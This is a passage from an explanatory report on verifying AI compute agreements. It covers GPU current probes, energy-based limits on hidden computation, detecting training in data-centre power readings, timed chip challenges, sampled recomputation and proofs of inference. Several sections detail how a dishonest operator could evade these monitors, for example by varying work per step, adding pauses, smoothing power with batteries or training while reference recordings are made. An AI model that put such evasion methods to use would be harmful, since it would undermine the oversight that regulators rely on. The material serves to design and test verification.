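Kimpson built classifiers using Gargiulo and Kulp's method and tested them on new recordings from the same model of GPU. The version trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also labelled every window of genuine prefill as training. The version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of prefill windows but missed one of the three runs completely. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's version reached 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings rather than 97. But a verifier still can't assume that a classifier fitted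 in one laboratory will work at another site.

In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what a chip will run, and the verifier records the chip's current during that work. The verifier later monitors the chip and raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling these reference recordings, so the method doesn't need examples of prohibited work.

Kimpson measured the resemblance with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the reference recordings at randomly chosen values of their features. A five-second window that differs from the declared work is separated from the rest after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of the windows in a separate set of reference recordings exceeded.

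The experiment used one H200 NVL and a language model with 168 million weights, and produced 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows that contained prohibited training, although its reference data contained no examples of it. Those windows came from recordings Kimpson used to develop the method, so they are an easier test than new data would be.

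Kimpson then ran the check continuously over a day of recordings that had not been used to train it. An alarm began when the check flagged three out of five consecutive windows, each starting one second after the last. The day included 188 complete episodes of training, between 5 seconds and 4 minutes long, that alternated with declared inference. The check caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. None of the episodes had training running at the same time as inference, which is harder to separate from declared work.

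The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It spent only 28 minutes on decode and none on prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms for an honest operator whose chips are busy.

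An alarm only means that the chip did something the operator had not declared. Non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, and so would any honest workload that someone forgot to declare. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate but which doesn't by itself show a violation. This approach suits a treaty site with a short list of permitted workloads, but would be hard to apply to a commercial cloud, where customers constantly change their programs. Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow as an operator declared more kinds of work.

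The margin between honest and hidden work was also small. In the hardest run to detect, the lowest score was 0.658, and the threshold was 0.629. Recalculating the threshold from different samples of its recordings gave values as high as 0.641. Kimpson wrote all the AI workloads in PyTorch and did not adjust any disguise in response to the detector, so the margin has not yet been tested against custom kernels or an operator who learns from failed attempts. The experiment also left out the disguise that did best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

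### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends on a reference that someone has to record on the operator's chips. Kimpson found that a bad reference can make the check fail, either by raising constant alarms or by raising none.

Inspectors might record decode but forget to record the chip sitting idle. When Kimpson tested this mistake, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of declared idle time. The monitor would be useless, but the inspectors would notice immediately and could make a new recording.

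A smaller mistake, leaving idling out of only one part of the reference, did more damage. Some recordings in the reference define what declared work looks like, and others set the alarm threshold. Kimpson left idling out of the first group but kept it in the second. Idling then looked unusual and scored high, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Because it also raised no alarm on declared work, the monitor would have given inspectors no reason to suspect the operator.

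A dishonest operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the inspectors make the recordings used to set the monitor's threshold. When training made up only about 5 per cent of those recordings, the monitor stopped detecting one of the hidden runs altogether.

Inspectors can test a monitor by running a positive control, which is work they know to be training, and checking that the monitor flags it. A working monitor flagged 100 per cent of this training, while the one that had failed silently because of idling flagged only 0.17 per cent, so one test would have exposed the fault.

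The same test doesn't expose every fault. When Kimpson added just enough training to the threshold recordings to hide one run, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training. Training that has a chip to itself differs so much from declared work that it stays above the slightly raised threshold, but training that shares the chip with declared inference looks more like the reference and can fall below the threshold. A positive control therefore shows only that the monitor can detect work at least as unusual as the control. To test for subtler cheating, inspectors need controls that resemble declared work as closely as hidden training might, so they still have to consider how training could be disguised.

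Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recording under conditions in which the operator can't train. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a template have a similar problem, because they first need to know that the template came from a real warhead. Kimpson also recommends spreading the recording over several sessions. A reference made from about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29 per cent of decode from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of its own run.

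Witnessing the recording of the reference is difficult when the operator controls the software, because an inspector in the room can't tell from the probe alone what the chip is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier could instead record the reference on its own hardware. Kimpson notes that the recorded patterns would then have to carry over from the verifier's chips to the operator's, and the experiment used only one chip.

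### How much computation a power reading can hide

To enforce a FLOP threshold, a verifier must know how much work a chip did as well as what kind. If every operation took the same energy, the verifier could divide the energy the chip used by the energy per operation to get the number of operations. In their October 2026 study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far real conditions depart from this assumption.

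They assume that the verifier has an accurate meter and knows that the declared work really ran. The energy total then has three parts: the declared operations, any hidden operations, and the overhead the chip uses whether or not it is computing. The verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared work or the overhead should have taken, so it has to accept a range of totals as honest. Hidden work can fit inside that range:

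most hidden operations = (declared operations × range in energy per declared operation + range in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The true limit is the smaller of the two.

Their measurements on Nvidia's A100 show how loose this limit is. The chip can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose declared work uses 42 per cent of that, or about 131 trillion operations a second. Each operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the values in the matrices, so the declared work alone could draw anything from 144 to 287 watts. The overhead could vary by another 41 watts, which leaves about 184 watts that the verifier can't account for. The hidden operations that used the least energy, in an 8-bit format, took about 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts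 could power about 360 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 times the chip's whole 16-bit capacity.

That worst case is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead are all as favourable to the cheater as possible at once. The hidden operations that use the least energy also multiply zeros, which calculates nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore built pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy. The cheating runs hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true limit for a verifier with only a meter and the declared number format lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

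More information tightens the limit, and each row below includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier can establish or assume | Most hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The power drawn and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by repeating it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model layers they measured | 0.071 |
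| The chip was already loaded with work throughout, so its overhead varied less | 0.059 |

The limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the verifier repeats the declared work at the same clock speed and voltage as the operator's chip. Otherwise, the repeat gives the wrong energy use. No verifier can yet meet this condition because a power meter can't show either setting, so the limit stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might be able to pick up the clock frequency, but Kimpson and colleagues leave this for future work.

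The earlier example of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days had a ceiling of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the A100 shares applied to that cluster, 0.41 of the ceiling would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the European threshold, and 0.059 would be about 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and give no limit for many chips together. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, in a laboratory where nobody was tampering with it. An external meter would include cooling and power conversion too, which would loosen the limit.

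An energy total is therefore weak evidence that a developer stayed under a threshold. It can support other evidence, since a chip that uses much more energy than its declared work could need has done something else. A verifier who has only power readings can learn more from how power use changes over time than from the total.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Fitting a probe to every chip would give the clearest signal, but few operators would agree to it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect a realistic agreement to provide a meter on a rack or on the building's supply. At that level the dip from each chip's update is hard to pick out, but a large training run also produces a slower cycle, about once a second, in which its chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Inference has no such shared cycle,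 because the mix of requests in a server changes constantly.

The rhythm isn't perfectly regular. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run for hours. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of training when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. Their software cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the strongest continuous line from the first frame to the last, with a penalty for sudden jumps in frequency. If the line is strong enough, the software reports training. In simulated data-centre power readings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators had not tried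 to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

To detect a cycle that lasts about a second, the meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second reduced it to 32 per cent because that smooths away the cycle. The requirement rises to about 3.4 readings a second if the meter filters out fast changes before it samples, as many instruments do. A utility meter that logs energy every few minutes would be too slow.

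Kimpson and colleagues next tested eight disguises, assuming that the operator knows exactly how the detector works. Most of them barely reduced detection. Adding irregular pauses hid at most 24 per cent of five-minute windows and made training take about 2.6 times as long. Only extreme variation in the amount of work in each step worked well. In its strongest form, this disguise hid 73 per cent of windows without slowing the chips.

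That disguise makes the model learn less from the same data. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model this way, it needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality, and tuning the training settings reduced the extra compute only to 81 per cent. Another form of the disguise required 267 per cent more compute. The model had just 30 million weights, so the figures for a frontier model could be quite different.

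A verifier can also watch for longer than five minutes. Over a simulated day, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand per run, the monitor caught 87 per cent of runs that used the strongest disguise. Within six hours, it caught every run that used the form of disguise requiring more compute. Nearly all of the runs it missed over the day produced too little evidence for the test to catch them, however long it ran. If the simulation is right, a state willing to almost double its compute might therefore have about a one in eight chance of hiding a run indefinitely.

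None of these figures comes from a real data centre. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measured power. Real inference could be more regular than their model. Servers that only read prompts, or that work through a large batch of test questions, may repeat the same cycle as steadily as training does. A GPU's own power controls can also produce a slow rhythm. When the meter detects a regular cycle, someone still has to find out what caused it.

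Custom kernels could also weaken the rhythm even when the developer isn't trying to cheat. DeepSeek's fused kernels do arithmetic and communication at the same time, so power may drop less between steps. In the simulation, the tracker still detected every run when the operator filled in the low-power phase, but nobody has compared this with readings from a large run that uses such kernels. Training methods in which groups of chips work separately for long periods may not produce one shared rhythm, and the study doesn't cover training without synchronised steps.

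Batteries or other energy storage could smooth out the swings in the chips' power use so that the meter doesn't record them. An operator may have a good reason to install storage, because the swings from large training runs cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier can respond by putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the swings it hides. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to be there too.

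### Access to the hardware

Every version of this check requires the operator to give the verifier access, and sensors closer to the chip require more of it. A building meter needs one secure installation, while a probe on each chip needs access to every machine. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that regulators would probably have to monitor the probes continuously on site. The verifier also has to stop the operator from moving a probe, bypassing the cable or swapping in another chip.

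The two probe experiments used a plug-in card with its own supply cable, which a sensor can clip around, but the probe missed the current that the card draws through its slot. The GPUs in most large training clusters are modules that take their power from a shared circuit board, so they have no separate cables. Engineers would have to build a sensor into the board or measure several chips together. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs, and nobody yet knows how well the dip from one chip's update would stand out when several chips are measured together.

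## Testing chips with timed challenges and repeating sampled work

A probe on a supply cable measures the side effects of a computation, and the verifier has to infer the computation from them. The verifier can also ask for results. It can send a chip a task and time the answer, repeat some of the operator's past work and compare the outputs, or demand a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular text. A developer can't use custom kernels to evade these checks the way it can evade a software log, because the verifier judges the result, not the code that produced it.

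### Four timed challenges

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues designed four tasks for a verifier who trusts neither the host nor the chip. Each task includes fresh random numbers, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. The verifier checks that the answer is correct and measures how long it took. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer comes late.

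| Challenge | Part of the chip it occupies | Time needed to reach a verdict | Cost to normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | General arithmetic units and memory | Long | Constant load |
| Delay chain | General arithmetic units | Medium | Constant load |
| Matrix multiplication | Matrix units | Long | Constant heavy load |
| Memory test | Main memory | Short | Little power or speed, but most of the memory |

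In the hash puzzle, the chip has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, which it can do only by trial and error. If one input in 10,000 works, the chip needs 10,000 attempts on average, while the verifier can check the answer by computing one hash. Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzle on a T4, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, alongside language models. A model with 7 billion weights delayed the answers more than one with 1.1 billion. But solving times vary so much by chance that a single time is weak evidence of the chip's workload. Averaging 100 puzzles still leaves a typical error of about 10 per cent.

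The delay chain (a "verifiable delay function") is a long series of squarings in which each step uses the previous result, so extra processors can't speed it up. Its timings were far more consistent and grew roughly in proportion to the chain's length. But it runs on the chip's general arithmetic units, while AI models do most of their arithmetic on separate matrix units.

The matrix challenge uses those matrix units directly. On an H100, Monfared and colleagues multiplied square matrices with 32,768 rows. By the 2nkm formula, each multiplication takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, or at least 0.07 seconds at the chip's 16-bit peak. The verifier can check that C = AB without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether Cr equals A(Br), allowing for rounding. Five rounds of this test take about one two-thousandth as much arithmetic as the multiplication, and in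 the textbook version a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

The kernel affects how long a challenge takes. If the verifier based the deadline on an ordinary library routine, an operator with a faster kernel would have spare capacity on the chip, so the verifier has to base the deadline on the fastest kernel it can obtain.

For the memory test, the verifier fills most of the chip's memory with random data that can't be compressed. At an unpredictable moment, it asks for a hash that depends on data from throughout the block. If the operator has moved the block to the host's memory to free up space, the chip has to fetch the data over a slower connection. With a 60-gigabyte block on an H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, enough to notice over a network. A language model with 72 billion weights didn't fit beside the block and pushed part of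 the block out of the chip's memory, which also visibly delayed the answer.

A block of that size leaves 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100, enough to run a model with 7 billion weights but not to train it in the usual way. The test would therefore suit chips listed as idle in a company's job log, but not chips serving a large model, which needs the memory.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a research meeting held that May, describes a related proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to use memory challenges, or cryptographic proofs that a chip has erased its memory, as a foundation for proving what a data centre's chips are doing. This approach might not require the operator to replace or modify its hardware.

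Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators, not proofs. They didn't set thresholds for any of the challenges or measure how often each would miss hidden work or wrongly flag an honest operator. Another chip might also answer in place of the one being tested. They propose a fingerprint based on how a chip rounds its arithmetic, which can identify the GPU model but not the individual device. They accept that an identical GPU could be substituted, but that would be harder to accept for an inspector trying to count a site's chips.

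### Repeating a random sample

Recomputation checks the operator's real work, unlike timed challenges, which make chips do work that nobody needs. The operator records the input, output, model version and settings of each job, and sends the verifier a hash of each record as the work proceeds, so that it can't alter a record undetected later. The verifier then picks records at random, repeats the work on machines it trusts and compares the results.

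A small random sample can be enough to find false records. If 1 per cent of records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them, whether the operator has a million records or a billion. The share of false records matters much more. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks find one just 26 per cent of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent.

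These figures hold only if the verifier recognises every false record it draws. If it recognised only half of them, 300 checks would catch at least one false record 78 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of records are false. A training run lasting several weeks might be one record among millions of short conversations, so a sample of 300 records would almost certainly miss it. The verifier should therefore sample by chip-hour, so that a job's chance of selection rises with the compute it used.

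Repeating inference takes less computing time than doing it the first time. A model has to write its answer one token at a time, but a verifier who already has the whole answer can process it all at once, as if it were a prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is often three to five times as fast.

Recomputation works even if the operator controls its hosts and devices, because the verifier compares the results on its own machines. The difficult part is deciding whether two results match.

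### Why honest results differ

Chips store each number with limited precision and round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Each entry in a matrix product is the sum of thousands of smaller products. Different kernels add these in different orders, so two correct kernels can give slightly different answers.

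The same code can also give different results from one run to the next, because the order of its calculations may depend on how many requests the server is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests can affect which sub-networks process a token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one input 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The software always chose the token that the model scored highest, yet it produced 80 different outputs.

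Tiny numerical differences can change the rest of an answer because two candidate tokens sometimes have almost equal scores. Rounding then determines which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. A verifier who generated a second answer and compared the finished texts would accuse many honest operators.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by feeding the operator's text into the verifier's copy of the model and comparing one token at a time, so that a disagreement at one position doesn't carry over to the next. Language models also usually choose tokens partly at random. The software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total:

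total for a token = score + temperature × random number

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. If both sides start their random-number generators from the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so an honest operator's totals differ from the verifier's only through rounding. The verifier subtracts its total for the operator's reported token from its highest total. The gap is zero if the reported token has the verifier's highest total, small if rounding settled a near-tie, and often larger if the operator ran a different model.

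More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the tests. Given 300 tokens of output, the method ranked a copy of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers as more suspicious than the original in over 99.9 per cent of comparisons. This is a realistic case because cloud companies can save money by serving compressed models.

The verifier still needs a tolerance, meaning the largest average gap it will accept as rounding. Karvonen and colleagues set it from honest runs on trusted hardware. Including more types of hardware in those runs prevents false alarms but widens the range that counts as honest. For one Qwen model, pooling runs from Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips made it hard to detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The change was much easier to detect when the operator and verifier both used the same H200 setup.

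Custom kernels create the same problem. A verifier who repeats the work with standard PyTorch routines will get different results because of the developer's kernels and number formats. The verifier then has to accept larger differences, which could let an operator run a slightly different AI model undetected. To use a narrower tolerance, the verifier needs the developer's own code and preferably the same model of chip.

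Some custom kernels make the comparison easier. DeepSeek's kernels for V4, for example, produce results that don't depend on batching, so a verifier using the same code and chip model as the developer can require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. A regulator could reasonably ask for such kernels without restricting developers to a standard library.

Using the developer's code is also risky because a kernel may return a saved answer without doing the arithmetic, as some of Luo and colleagues' early kernels did. The verifier should first test each kernel against a plain version of the same operation, using fresh random inputs. The developer also has to allow its weights and code onto the verifier's machines. Those machines would probably have to stay on the developer's site, perhaps as attested hosts that both sides can check.

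An operator can also send a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results with each answer. *TOPLOC*, by Ong and colleagues (2025), uses fingerprints that tolerate differences in GPU and order of addition. It reports detecting every change to the model, prompt or number format in its tests. But Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold misses minor changes such as compression. Their own version detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. Any such fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. The shared seed provides stronger evidence that the model wrote the text.

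### Training transcripts

Researchers had proposed recomputation for training before most of this work on inference. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips should occasionally log a hash of the weights they were training. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). An inspector would read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer which training run produced each hash. To test the transcript, the inspector would load one checkpoint, train on the recorded data, and see whether the resulting weights were close to those in the next checkpoint.

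*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* contains a similar rule for international agreements. Developers would give at least one independent body a commitment to every checkpoint and its training data, without revealing either. This would stop a developer from making up a training history after an inspector asked questions.

Repeating even a small sample of a training run can take a lot of compute. Suppose a developer divides a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 10,000 equal stretches and the verifier repeats 300 of them. That takes 3 per cent of the original compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nearly half of what DeepSeek-V3's training took. If the run is divided into more stretches, repeating 300 takes less compute, but there are more checkpoints to store. At 16 bytes per weight, a common figure, a checkpoint of a model the size of V3 takes about 10.7 terabytes, so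 10,000 of them would take about 107,000 terabytes.

Rounding is also a bigger problem in training than in inference. Each training step starts from the weights the last step produced, so small differences can accumulate, and checking a longer stretch requires a wider tolerance. A wider tolerance could let the developer depart further from the declared run without the verifier noticing. Deterministic kernels would help here too, provided the verifier has the same kind of cluster.

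The inference results above don't show how well a transcript check would work on a frontier training run. *AViD Workshop 2026* listed assurance about training, including evidence of the compute used, as a direction for future research.

### Proofs of inference

Recomputation requires the developer to show its model to the verifier or to a machine that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights, and later proves that those weights produced a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. Roughly, the developer encodes the whole calculation so that an error anywhere would spoil much of the encoding, and the checking software tests the encoding at random points.

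The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs has been that they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

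That changed in November with Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which presents a prototype named FlashProve. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be part of a toolkit for checking compliance with pacing rules. It tested the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that a single H100 proved about 110 tokens a second. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

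Constantin cites Anthropic's figure that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The range comes from two comparisons in Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across the test runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load, as running the model on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used inference program. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the ordinary version used 8-bit numbers while FlashProve used 4-bit weights, as Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

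A provider couldn't prove every answer, because each GPU serving customers would need 70 or more others to produce proofs. But FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has answered, so a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one token in a thousand would add about 7 to 9.5 per cent to the provider's GPU time. Proving a fixed sample of 300 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, would take one H100 about 47 minutes and give the same 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that used another model for 1 per cent of its answers. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the verifier had chosen.

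Checking is easy by comparison. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on ordinary processors. The provider also spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment to the weights, which covers roughly 16 million requests.

FlashProve isn't ready for most commercial work. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far fewer than an AI agent reads and writes in a typical software task. Anthropic describes the project as "intermediate progress". The guarantee also depends on the software being correct. The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol's main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the code that runs match exactly. People still have to compare them by hand.

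Sampling within a single calculation takes less compute. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to a record of the calculation's steps. The commitment uses a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets the provider later reveal one entry and show that it belonged to the original record. The client then asks for entries along randomly chosen paths. On Llama-2-7B and a small image model, this cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds. The check provides less certainty because the client examines only part of the calculation.

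For rules about training, the biggest gap is that a proof of inference shows which weights produced an answer but not how the developer made them. A model trained in violation of a compute threshold could still give answers with valid proofs. FlashProve covers only inference, so Ansari's rating of cryptographic proof of training as a research project still applies. The rule being enforced determines whether a regulator needs evidence about training or only about the models a site runs.

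### Work that nobody declared

Recomputation and proofs test only the jobs an operator has declared. If every sampled record is genuine, the verifier can conclude that few of the records are false, but it learns nothing about a job that never produced a record. That job might have run on the same chips at another time, or on chips the verifier doesn't know about. According to Razzaq, one of the uses Anthropic proposes for FlashProve is confirming that hardware serves inference. The proofs alone can't establish this, because a valid proof shows that some chip ran the approved model but doesn't show what the other chips were doing.

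A verifier could estimate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and compare the total with the number of chips on site. Custom kernels make this estimate uncertain. One of Luo and colleagues' kernels ran 1.71 times as fast as an established library. If an operator's whole workload ran faster than the verifier assumed by the same factor, work expected to take an hour would take only 35 minutes. Measuring the developer's own code would reduce the error, but the verifier would need to know that it had received the code the operator actually uses.

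The memory test comes closest to ruling out other work, because a chip can't train a large model in memory that is full of the verifier's data. But it covers only the chip under test, and only while the data stays in memory. Once the chip goes back to serving customers, its memory holds the operator's model again, and the verifier needs other evidence, such as readings from a power sensor, to look for undeclared work.

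## Combining the checks at one site

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s and has told a verifier that the chips do only inference. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, the whole site could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in about 29 days. About 3,250 of the chips could do it in 90 days, while 1,000 would need nearly ten months. A verifier enforcing only the threshold can therefore tolerate some unexplained chip-hours, but not a third of the site's total. Under a rule against all training, the verifier can tolerate far fewer, because one server can fine-tune a small model in a few hours.

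### Which checks survive

| Check | Control of the program | Control of the host | Control of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework counters and logs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Company's job log | Survives if the scheduler keeps it | Fails, unless the totals match an independent chip count | Same as for the host |
| Chip-hour ceiling | Survives | Survives if inspectors count the chips | Survives if inspectors can also identify the chips |
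| Activity counters with a classifier | Works against PyTorch disguises; untested on custom kernels | Fails on today's chips | Fails |
| Built-in meters and guarantee processors | Would survive, but nobody has built a complete system | Would survive if the hardware protects the readings | Depends on how hard tampering is and whether inspectors notice it |
| Current probe on each chip | Promising; untested on custom kernels | Same, if inspectors witness the reference recording | Same, if seals also protect the probe, cable and chip |
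| Power meter for the building | Promising in simulation only | Same | Same, if no hidden storage or supply bypasses the meter |
| Timed memory test | Survives while the test data fills the memory | Same | Weaker, because another chip might answer |
| Repeating sampled work | Survives for declared jobs | Survives if the operator commits to its records first | Same as for the host |
| Proofs of inference | Survives for declared answers | Same | Same |

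The company owns this site, so it controls the host. The verifier can still count the chips, repeat sampled jobs, ask for proofs and attach sensors. Only memory tests on idle chips and the sensors could directly reveal work that the company didn't declare.

If the company were renting space in someone else's data centre, the cloud provider could also supply billing records and counter readings. If the site belonged to a state that also controlled the chip vendor, the verifier would have to plan for the state controlling the device itself.

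### Four claims in one declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, provides a way to find the gaps in a set of checks. Applied to this site, it splits the company's declaration into four claims:

- The declared jobs ran as the company described them.
- The models, data and code in those jobs comply with the rules.
- The 10,000 chips did no other large-scale work.
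- The company has no other large group of chips.

A cheater needs to get past the checks on only one of these claims and will choose the one with the weakest checks. Suppose the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false job record, 90 per cent for a prohibited model, 70 per cent for hidden work on the known chips and 30 per cent for a second site. A company that cheats will then use a second site and face a 30 per cent risk of detection. Better proofs of inference wouldn't raise that risk, but adding a second, independent way of finding hidden sites that also has a 30 per cent chance of success would raise it to 51 per cent. Baker and colleagues add that a cheater could combine small violations of several claims into a large one, so the limit for each claim should be lower than the overall limit.

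Custom kernels cause the most trouble for the third claim, that the declared jobs account for the site's 240,000 chip-hours a day. Suppose the verifier has confirmed about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP of declared inference in a day. At 40 per cent utilisation, that work would take every chip-hour. But if the company's kernels reach 50 per cent, it takes only 192,000. The remaining 48,000 chip-hours are equivalent to 2,000 chips running all day, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months at 50 per cent utilisation.

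The verifier could assume 50 per cent utilisation from the start, but then an honest company that reached only 40 per cent would appear to be missing 48,000 chip-hours a day. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping honest operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation. They also suggest monitoring the chips' physical signature, because a change that speeds up the work may also alter the signature.

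If kernels change the pattern of current a chip draws, though, routine upgrades will cause alarms. A monitor that compares each chip's current with reference recordings could flag thousands of chips on the day the company installs a faster kernel. The company would have to tell inspectors about each upgrade so they could make new recordings. Now that AI agents can write kernels in days, inspectors could have to do this often.

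### How many alarms inspectors would face

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of half-minute windows. If all 10,000 chips ran permitted work, it would flag about 306 chips in each window, or roughly 880,000 chip-windows a day. Kimpson's current monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour. If each alarm took an inspector ten minutes to resolve, the site would need about 190 inspectors on duty at all times.

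These figures scale up small studies and only illustrate the problem. The first comes from counters that the company at this site could falsify. The second depends on a single alarm in 8.8 hours, on a chip that was idle for most of that time. One alarm in 8.8 hours is statistically compatible with anything from about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour across the site, and busy chips might behave differently.

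The verifier could reduce the number of false alarms by judging whole servers instead of single chips. Ten thousand chips make 1,250 servers of eight. If a server raised an alarm only when at least five of its chips were flagged in the same window, and the errors were independent, the 3.06 per cent rate would produce about five server alarms a day. But chips that serve the same model do similar things at the same time, so their errors will often coincide. If all eight chips in a server always erred together, about 38 servers would raise alarms in every window.

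Even then, grouping alarms by job would save work. If the site ran 40 kinds of job, inspectors would have at most 40 explanations to check, however many chips each job used. A hidden run would need about 3,250 chips working together to reach 10²⁵ FLOP within 90 days, so a verifier enforcing only that threshold can give low priority to an alarm on one server.

A second improvement is to investigate only alarms that persist, since a training run that matters at this site lasts for weeks. Legitimate programs that constantly resemble training would still raise alarms, but inspectors would have to investigate each program only once and could then watch for changes from its normal level.

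The verifier should count the flagged windows over a day instead of requiring an unbroken alarm, because training may alternate with inference. At the classifier's average error rate, an honest chip would have about 88 flagged windows a day. A chip that trained for a tenth of the day would have about 350, assuming the average detection rate of 95 per cent for unfamiliar disguises. Real programs will be harder to tell apart than these averages suggest, because some honest ones will have far more than 88 flagged windows.

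Some alarms will stay ambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification. The verifier could then examine the suspicious servers more closely, for example by repeating a larger share of their jobs. If doubts remained, inspectors could ask to see normally confidential information, such as the code. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the company switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation. This would stop a violation on those chips but cost an honest company a lot of money, so the parties should agree in advance on what evidence justifies it.

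### What a disguise costs the company

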